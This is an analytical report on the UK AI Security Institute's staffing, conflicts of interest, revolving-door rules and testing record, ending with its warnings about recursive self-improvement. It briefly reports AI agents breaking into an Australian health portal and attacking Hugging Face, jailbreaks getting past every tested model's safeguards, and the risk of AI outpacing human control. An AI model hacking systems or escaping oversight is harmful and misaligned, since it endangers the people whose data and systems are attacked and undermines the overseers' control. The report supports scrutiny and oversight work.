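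Declaring an interest to a department doesn't always make it public. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped create AISI, has sat on its advisory board since November 2023. DSIT maintained that he had declared everything relevant, but it left several of his AI interests out of his public register, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. The outlet later got the full list, which covered nearly 500 technology firms, through a freedom of information request (Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*).

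Even a complete declaration covers only a person's current interests, so it would not show that a tester hopes to join Google DeepMind next year.

### Selling shares: the Hogarth case

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, became chair of the taskforce that preceded AISI. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, DSIT promised measures against conflicts of interest from the start of his role, including the sale of his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

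DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms of his agreement. He held stakes in four companies directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his stakes in the first three and arranged not to gain personally from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT considered out of scope. The agreement barred him from decisions on buying from companies in which he had an interest, and from passing on non-public information.

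DSIT fixed the sale price of the chair's shares at their value when he took up the post, so any later gain went to the buyer. Shares in a private company can take months to sell, and in that time a chair might learn or do something that affects their value.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 it could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express. That would be a 225-fold increase, though Hogarth's stake would have grown by less because the company issued new shares. The size of his stake isn't public, but a hundredfold rise would have turned a $50,000 stake into $5 million. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" and said that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision at all", though he still thought it was right.

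Hogarth received what his shares were worth in 2023, though he could not have known then how much he was giving up. A company researcher is in a worse position. Suppose she has $2 million of vested stock and $2 million unvested. When she resigns, she loses the unvested half without compensation. If the institute then makes her sell the rest, she ends up with $2 million before tax, whereas an investor who owned $4 million of the same shares outright would get $4 million. The investor would probably also have other wealth and might keep his main job, as Hogarth did at the investment firm Plural, while the researcher has to live on a government salary.

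She might not be able to sell her shares immediately, because of the limits on staff sales after Anthropic's listing. An institute that required her to sell everything before she started could wait months for her.

DSIT used a milder arrangement when Clifford became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, records that he had to sell his stake in Faculty but could keep other AI investments. He could not make new ones or change the size of his holdings without permission from the department's top official. A similar freeze would suit the researcher until she can sell. It would prevent her from trading on inside information, but she would still gain if the company did well, so she should stay away from its tests until then.

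US law is stricter. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a specific matter that could affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Testing one company's model would almost certainly count as such a matter. One exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies, which is 180 shares at Anthropic's listing price of $83. Employees who have to sell can postpone capital gains tax if they get a certificate before selling and reinvest the money in government bonds or diversified funds. This helps people whose shares have risen a lot, but it doesn't replace unvested stock.

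### Standing aside

A tester who has sold all their shares in a former employer may still have friends there or a grudge against it. US ethics rules therefore set a cooling-off period. For a year after leaving a company, federal employees should generally not work on matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though an ethics official can authorise the work. The period is two years if the company made them a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job. The longer period could apply to a researcher whose company let them keep unvested stock when they left for the testing centre.

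A small institute loses a lot when a new hire cannot work on a former employer's models for a full year. If AISI applied the rule to a former OpenAI researcher on a 24-month appointment, she would be unable to work on the models she knows best for half of her time there. A reasonable compromise would let her explain how such models work and suggest attacks, while colleagues run the tests and write up the results.

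Staff who withdraw from one company's tests can also have a conflict of interest when they test its rivals' models. A former OpenAI employee who tests an Anthropic model could help OpenAI, even unintentionally, by being especially thorough.

Recusal is even harder for the head of an organisation. In the summer of 2026 Clifford accepted a senior job at Anthropic, leading its work with governments outside the US. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it connected with AI. According to a letter from the science minister to MPs (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed in August that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

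Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that Matt Clifford's position created "a clear conflict of interest", and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair on 6 September, four days after Anthropic's public announcement. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question, but listed the safeguards for a two-month handover, including that ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic while Clifford remained. Clifford's new job therefore restricted the whole agency. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody alleged he had done anything improper.

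### Loaned staff

Secondees have a more direct conflict, because they usually expect to return to the employer that lent them. US law bars private companies from paying federal employees for government work. The exceptions include loans of staff from universities and non-profits, which the centre can use. British departments are freer to borrow people from companies.

Secondments can get round the UK's rules on jobs officials take after leaving government. According to openDemocracy, the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, hired a senior DSIT civil servant who was leading the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to their old job. The rules are meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues, but this official was still working beside them.

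AISI should not borrow testers from a company whose models it tests, however skilled the testers are. University researchers are less likely to have a conflict of interest, but their laboratories may depend on grants or free computing from an AI company, so AISI should ask about such support before the loan begins.

### Jobs after government

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the jobs that ministers and top officials took after leaving, until the government closed it in October 2025. According to *ACOBA's closure*, former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's head, Stuart (2025), notes in *Advising on exits* that the Commission now advises on exits as well as regulating entry. Departments still decide most cases themselves, under the Cabinet Office's *Business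 Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*.

| Rank on leaving | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need an application | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or director general | Two years | All | Usually the prime minister, on the Commission's advice |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those that meet a listed trigger | The department |
| Lower grades | One year, exceptionally two | Those that meet a listed trigger | The department |

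Most AISI researchers seem to belong in the last row, judging by their base salaries. The rules also cover temporary staff. The triggers include official dealings with the new employer in the past two years and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who moves to any frontier developer will probably meet at least one of these triggers. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move AI policy and engagement with AISI to the Cabinet Office (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). The Cabinet Office, which owns the rules, presumably now decides these applications too.

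The department can approve a job or, for up to two years after the person's last day, ban lobbying, restrict the work or impose a wait. If someone knows too much about competitors, it can advise against taking the job. The Cabinet Office's accompanying guidance treats a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. This makes sense for a surveyor or a doctor, but an AI tester's return to the industry can be a reason for more concern, because someone who always meant to go back had the strongest reason to please the industry.

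The department can set light conditions on departing staff. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. The conditions included keeping privileged information confidential, but there was no waiting period or lobbying ban. In March 2025, a deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic's external affairs team 18 days after leaving. She was barred from engaging with the government for three months and from lobbying for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year, although she could work on the government's existing agreement with the company. DSIT did not describe either of them as AISI staff.

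Those two are among ten cases the department published for January 2025 to March 2026, including four in the release from DSIT (2026). None lists a post at AISI, but AISI staff may still have left, because departments publish only the cases of senior civil servants. Politicians' moves get more publicity. ACOBA published its advice when Rishi Sunak, who had created AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and its *Advice Letter* imposed conditions, including a limit on his role. A tester may know far more than a former prime minister about an unreleased model, but the public would not see the tester's application.

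The rules are also hard to enforce. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, found no meaningful penalty for breaking them. The watchdog suggested exploring sanctions, including against the new employer, but warned that a punitive system could deter talented people from joining government. *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (Markson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Civil Service Commission began its first audit of departments' decisions on lower grades. The audit is likely to reveal more about AISI's leavers than anything departments publish now.

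The lobbying ban is mostly irrelevant to testers. The bigger risk is that a tester who has learned how to break Google's safeguards takes that knowledge to Anthropic, where nobody can check whether they are using it. A short wait between the two jobs would help, because an unreleased model's secrets lose much of their value once the model is on sale. After consulting the Cabinet Office, the department can pay people during the wait if it can't find them other work. Three months would cost £36,250 for a researcher on £145,000, so twenty such leavers a year would cost £725,000, about 1% of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI should make the wait a standard term for staff who test unreleased models, and tell candidates about it before they accept.

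The US rules carry criminal penalties, but they mostly restrict contact with the government rather than the choice of employer. Former employees may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter that they worked on personally and substantially, such as its testing agreement. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year. Senior staff may not lobby their old department for a year, but most of the centre's researchers are probably paid too little for this rule to apply. Employees who start discussing a job with a company must also withdraw from matters affecting it. They can generally join the company as soon as they leave the centre and advise it behind the scenes.

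### Who has left, and where they went

At least four of the six leaders listed on AISI's website in March 2025 had left those posts by November 2026. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office attributed this to "personal circumstances" and said she would stay on as AISI's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Irving left for family reasons and to start a non-profit. AISI gives no date or reason for Yarin Gal's departure as research director.

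None of the stated destinations is an AI company, but these are prominent people whose moves tend to be announced. A young engineer who left AISI for Google DeepMind might not appear in any official list.

The US centre has had faster turnover at the top. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 after about a year and later joined Anthropic. Two more heads, Collin Burns and Chris Fall, left in 2026. Former staff say people below the leadership have also left, but there are no public figures on how many or where they went.

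Neither institute publishes an average length of stay. Leung spent about three years in her full-time role at AISI, and Irving, who joined in April 2024, stayed at most about two and a half. Averaging these cases wouldn't be useful because AISI is only three years old, so the average would leave out anyone who goes on to stay longer.

The average length of stay strongly affects how many people AISI must recruit. If 100 technical staff stay for two years each, AISI has to replace about 50 a year. If they stay for three, it has to replace about 33. If a recruit needs six months to become fully productive, a third year also raises their fully productive time from 18 months to 30.

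### Does movement help or soften the tests?

The British rules start from the principle that movement between government and other sectors is in the public interest. Former company researchers know how developers build models and where safeguards tend to be weak. Those who return to a company can tell its engineers what a serious outside test looks like. Clifford gave a related reason for his own move, saying that companies and governments will make the most important decisions about AI together.

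Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy, a group that campaigns for open government, objected that a company gains a huge advantage when someone brings it inside knowledge of such a sensitive policy. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek report on the appointment, quotes both men. Another worry is that testers will go easy on a company that might hire them.

Research on older agencies is mixed on whether officials favour firms that might later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US stock-market regulator, and its results mostly fitted the opposite idea, that lawyers pursue cases harder to show future employers what they can do. There were some signs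 of leniency among those based in Washington.

An AISI red-teamer is probably more like the lawyers, because companies hire red-teamers for their ability to break things. According to The Indian Express, AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, and needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That testing does not seem lenient, although nobody knows what a team with no company ties would have found.

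Leniency is more likely in decisions that outsiders never see, such as which risks to test, when to stop attacking a model, and whether to include a finding in the public report. Testers also gain no reputation from a tough result that stays secret, so the US centre's halt to publication is a problem for its independence as well as its recruitment. An institute can reduce the risk of leniency by deciding before testing starts how long an attack must last, and by having someone without ties to the company review the decision to stop.

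### Keeping knowledge when people leave

A test such as Zero Energy takes months to build, so a two-year appointment is short. If the people who built it leave, their successors need to know why each part is there before they can repair the test or build a harder version.

Some of what departing staff know can go into shared tools. AISI's Inspect software, for example, lets a new recruit rerun an old evaluation without help from its author. Written records should include the attacks that failed, because those rarely appear in published reports and a newcomer could waste weeks repeating them. Judgement, such as a sense of when a model's safeguards are close to failing, is harder to record in code and notes. People learn it by working together, so at least two people should understand each important test, and a successor should ideally start two or three months before the expert leaves.

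Three months of that overlap for a researcher on £145,000 adds £36,250 in salary, the same as a three-month wait before a company job. An institute can sometimes combine the overlap and the wait by taking the leaver off new models and having them spend their last months documenting old tests and training a replacement. It also needs some permanent staff who remember why it made its earlier choices. Leung's part-time role is another way to keep experience, but each outside post a former leader takes needs its own check for conflicts.

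## Judging whether the arrangement works

An institute can hire excellent people on good terms and still make little difference, so judging it requires measuring its results as well as its staffing. There is good public evidence that AISI tests important models quickly and that ministers use its findings, but less evidence that its tests have made the models safer. In September 2026, the White House showed how easily another government could interrupt AISI's supply of models.

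### Measures an auditor could apply

Some of the evidence in this table comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results.

| Measure | What to count | Where to find evidence on AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill technical posts | Days from approving a vacancy to the recruit's first day | AISI's own records, set against the civil-service average of 100 days |
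| Offers accepted | Share of technical offers accepted, with reasons for refusals | AISI's own records |
| Length of stay | Share of recruits still there after one, two and three years | AISI's own records, plus public cases, mostly of leaders |
| Models tested before release | Share of all major releases, including models that AISI never received | Press reports and AISI's publications |
| Time from access to report | Days until AISI briefs ministers, and days until it publishes | Public dates for a few tests |
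| Faults found and fixed | Weaknesses reported, fixed, and still fixed when AISI tests again | Ministers' statements and system cards |
| Decisions changed | Actions by ministers, agencies or developers that rely on a finding | Letters, official guidance and speeches |

The staffing measures show whether the exceptions to civil-service rules are worth having. If AISI takes as long as the rest of government to fill a technical post, its special permissions aren't making hiring much faster. But AISI could also fill posts faster by accepting weaker candidates, so an auditor should look at the quality of the work too. It also matters why candidates turn down offers or withdraw, because low salaries and slow vetting need different remedies.

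The number of models AISI has tested should be compared with the number it could have tested. Public reports from September to November 2026 cover four major models. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, before the model's wider release. AISI did not have Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. Three out of four is a good rate for a body with no legal powers, though the count omits any model whose testing was not reported.

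AISI published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 21 days after the reported start of testing. By then the model had been on sale for about two weeks, so the report could help organisations defend themselves but came too late to influence the release. An auditor should therefore record separately when AISI informed the developer, ministers and the public.

Parliament has had to wait longer than ministers. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September its chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The government was reorganising AISI's parent department that summer, which may explain some of the delay. But MPs can reasonably expect to question AISI in return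 for its unusual freedoms over pay and hiring.

### The Mythos Preview test

In April 2026, AISI quickly tested Claude Mythos Preview and published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the weakly defended range it had used before Zero Energy. Mythos Preview completed the range three times and was the first model to do so.

The three successes proved that the model could do it, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it would succeed. A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit the result. An attacker who can keep trying needs only a modest rate. At 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. The weak defences limit the finding more than the small number of attempts does, because many real networks would be harder to break into.

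Ministers used the result almost immediately. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). They said AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as quoted in *Government publishes open letter to businesses* by the law firm Wiggin. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning in the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

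They might have written even without AISI, since Anthropic had already made the alarming announcement that Mythos could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. AISI had no product to sell and had tested earlier models, so it could tell ministers whether the claim was true and how large the advance was.

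Ministers also rely on AISI to judge how fast the danger is growing, so an auditor should compare its expectations with what happened. In December 2025 AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At the December rate, task length would grow nearly threefold in a year; at a five-month doubling time, it would grow more than fivefold. A department that planned its cyber defences on the December figure would have prepared too slowly. AISI also hadn't expected any public model to complete Zero Energy, its harder range, in 2026. The pace may really have changed, and AISI corrected its estimate within months, but in both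 cases the models improved faster than it had expected.

### Faults found and fixed

It is harder to show that the AI Security Institute's tests make models safer. The best public figure comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. The institute's red team measured how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The red team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

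An attack that takes specialists several hours is beyond many casual users. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, they can share it, so the time the first attacker needed is a poor guide to how long later attackers will need.

AISI can't claim all the credit for the improvement. Company engineers built the better safeguards, and the companies had their own red teams and commercial reasons to improve them. AISI could look for its effect by comparing the safeguards of developers that gave it early access with those of developers that didn't, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges that protection varies between companies. But that comparison could mislead, because a company that takes safety seriously is probably more willing to share its models.

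Narayan, the minister responsible for AISI, told Parliament that companies fixed many of the weaknesses AISI found. This is the most direct claim that AISI's testing changes products. To check it, an auditor would need to see the original fault, the developer's change and the result of a second test. A change that blocks only the exact prompts AISI used would be recorded as a fix even though the weakness remained.

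AISI could publish the total number of serious faults it reported, how many of them developers fixed before release, and how long the fixes took, without exposing any company's secrets. The government already does something similar for its own computer systems. Narayan said in October that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, The Tribune reports.

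### How the US centre compares

The most specific comparison of the two institutes comes from Transformer, which reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. This is evidence that AISI contributed more to what the companies disclosed about those models, but it covers only two documents, both from summer 2026. Developers also decide what their cards include. The US centre can test in classified settings, and a company might not be free to publish those findings.

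The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it was active despite the lack of public findings. Transformer's sources said it was still testing frontier models in the summer, and the article describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But the administration stopped its model assessments from appearing in June, and outsiders have had little evidence for judging its work since then.

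AISI publishes much more, although not all of it is research. Its posts from late May to the end of June 2026 include joint diplomatic announcements with Germany and Australia. They also include RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, and the release of some of the software behind AISI's evaluations (AI Security Institute). An auditor should give these more weight than the announcements because other researchers can check the test and reuse the software.

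AISI has roughly six to nine times the centre's money, more than three times its staff, and better links with the rest of its government. Any of these could explain its stronger public record, and they reinforce one another, since ministers who value an institute give it money, which pays for staff. Because the two institutes differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference is responsible. Legal authority is the easiest explanation to rule out, because neither body can force a developer to hand over a model.

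The centre's appropriation was $10 million in each of three years, but it stopped publishing assessments during that period, in June 2026. Lack of money can't explain the change, which was a political decision. More money would therefore not get the centre publishing again unless the administration also allowed it.

A small staff could well explain much of the shortage of US findings in system cards. Attacking a model's safeguards takes many hours of skilled work, and a small team with many duties has fewer hours for each model. IFP, an American think tank, recommends giving the US institute at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. If Congress provided the money and nothing else changed, the results would show how much of the shortage was due to a lack of resources.

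### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the report in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the US had the model and that AISI was in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

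The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked for an American review first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

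The White House had a real security concern. A day earlier, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports. A government that learns of a dangerous new hacking tool has good reason to repair its own networks before more people, even trusted allies, get access to it.

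The request was for a delay, and British officials played down its effect, according to Business Standard. But a delay can make AISI miss the whole period in which its findings are most useful. About two and a half weeks passed between Politico's report and Narayan's announcement that Britain had secured access, while AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly lasted only four days. If a developer gives testers a model a few days before release, a wait that long pushes the test past the release date, too late for the developer to fix what AISI finds before customers start using the product.

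De Zoete's defence, as quoted in Mint, was that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", and he pointed to GPT-6 Astra. This is a fair argument about general trends, because leading developers often reach similar abilities within months of one another, but a poor one about any particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from the same company, yet only the newer one could complete Zero Energy. Safeguards also differ between companies, so testing OpenAI's can't show whether Anthropic's work.

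Britain regained access through diplomacy. Narayan said on 12 October that the government had worked with Washington and the developers for weeks, including at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. He named one new model under test, Gemini 4 Argon, but it came from Google, which the reported White House request hadn't mentioned. AISI's November test is better evidence that OpenAI's models were available again. Neither his statement nor that test establishes that AISI received Mythos 5.1.

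AISI's expertise helped British ministers argue for access, because they could offer the US and the companies something useful, but it didn't let them insist on it. An institute outside the US could reduce the risk by agreeing with Washington in advance how long an American review may last, and by arranging for both countries to test at the same time. The British and American institutes already have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, which would be an obvious place for those terms.

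### The letter of 29 November

Ministers also expect AISI to warn them about dangers that no single test can measure. On 29 November 2026 its two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, with concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors judged that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

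The directors said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times).

The directors' warning is expert judgement, which deserves a different kind of weight from a result such as 12 successful runs out of 12. AISI runs simplified tests of whether models can do AI research, but the warning also concerns how much companies rely on AI in their own laboratories, which those tests don't measure. AISI's staff reportedly don't learn how the leading models are trained, so on that point they depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. The directors were right to call themselves highly uncertain about whether AI could outpace human control, and Burnham kept that caveat when he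 quoted them to MPs.

Burnham had the letter published on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what he announced with it: a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards for the talks. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

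AISI's advice was probably one of several causes of all this. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the letter and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. AISI's advice also gave him a conclusion he could quote in public from a source that was neither a company nor a political ally.

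He has limited power to act on that conclusion. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but their cooperation is voluntary. Any agreement that bound the American developers would need their own government's support, and President Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### Are these bodies too weak?

Critics argue that AISI has shown the danger clearly enough for Parliament to act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that the case for this once rested heavily on hypothetical abilities, but argues that Mythos has made them real. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes a law against developing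 superintelligence and suggests AISI as a regulator because of its expertise. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models strengthened this argument. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee chair then asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. OpenAI was already one of AISI's regular partners, so cooperation with an institute is not enough to prevent a serious accident inside a company.

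The defenders reply, as ministers do, that companies would share less with a body that could punish them. They can also point to the United States, where in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The defenders' argument is stronger against making AISI the regulator than against regulation itself. Parliament could give AISI a right to test models and leave penalties to a separate body, which would keep the testers' daily contact with company engineers technical. Such a right couldn't overrule the White House, but it would deal with a developer that refused access for its own reasons. So far, AISI has had to rely on developers agreeing to give access.

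Another complaint is that AISI keeps too many findings private, so the public can't tell whether a company fixed a serious fault or merely promised to. Secrecy is justified while attackers could still exploit a fault, and for details that would help someone make a weapon. It is harder to justify after the developer has fixed the fault. Computer-security researchers often tell the company first and publish later. AISI could do the same by setting a default delay before publication, with exceptions for weapons work.

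Critics of the narrow remit focus on the UK institute's change of name in February 2025, when bias and freedom of speech were excluded from its work. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could endanger national security.

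Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that AISI's work would not change. The new focus did cover some harms to ordinary people. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. With just over 100 technical staff, AISI would have to test for weapons and hacking less thoroughly if it took on bias. AISI therefore has good reason to specialise, provided that ministers give another body the staff and access to test for the harms it leaves out.
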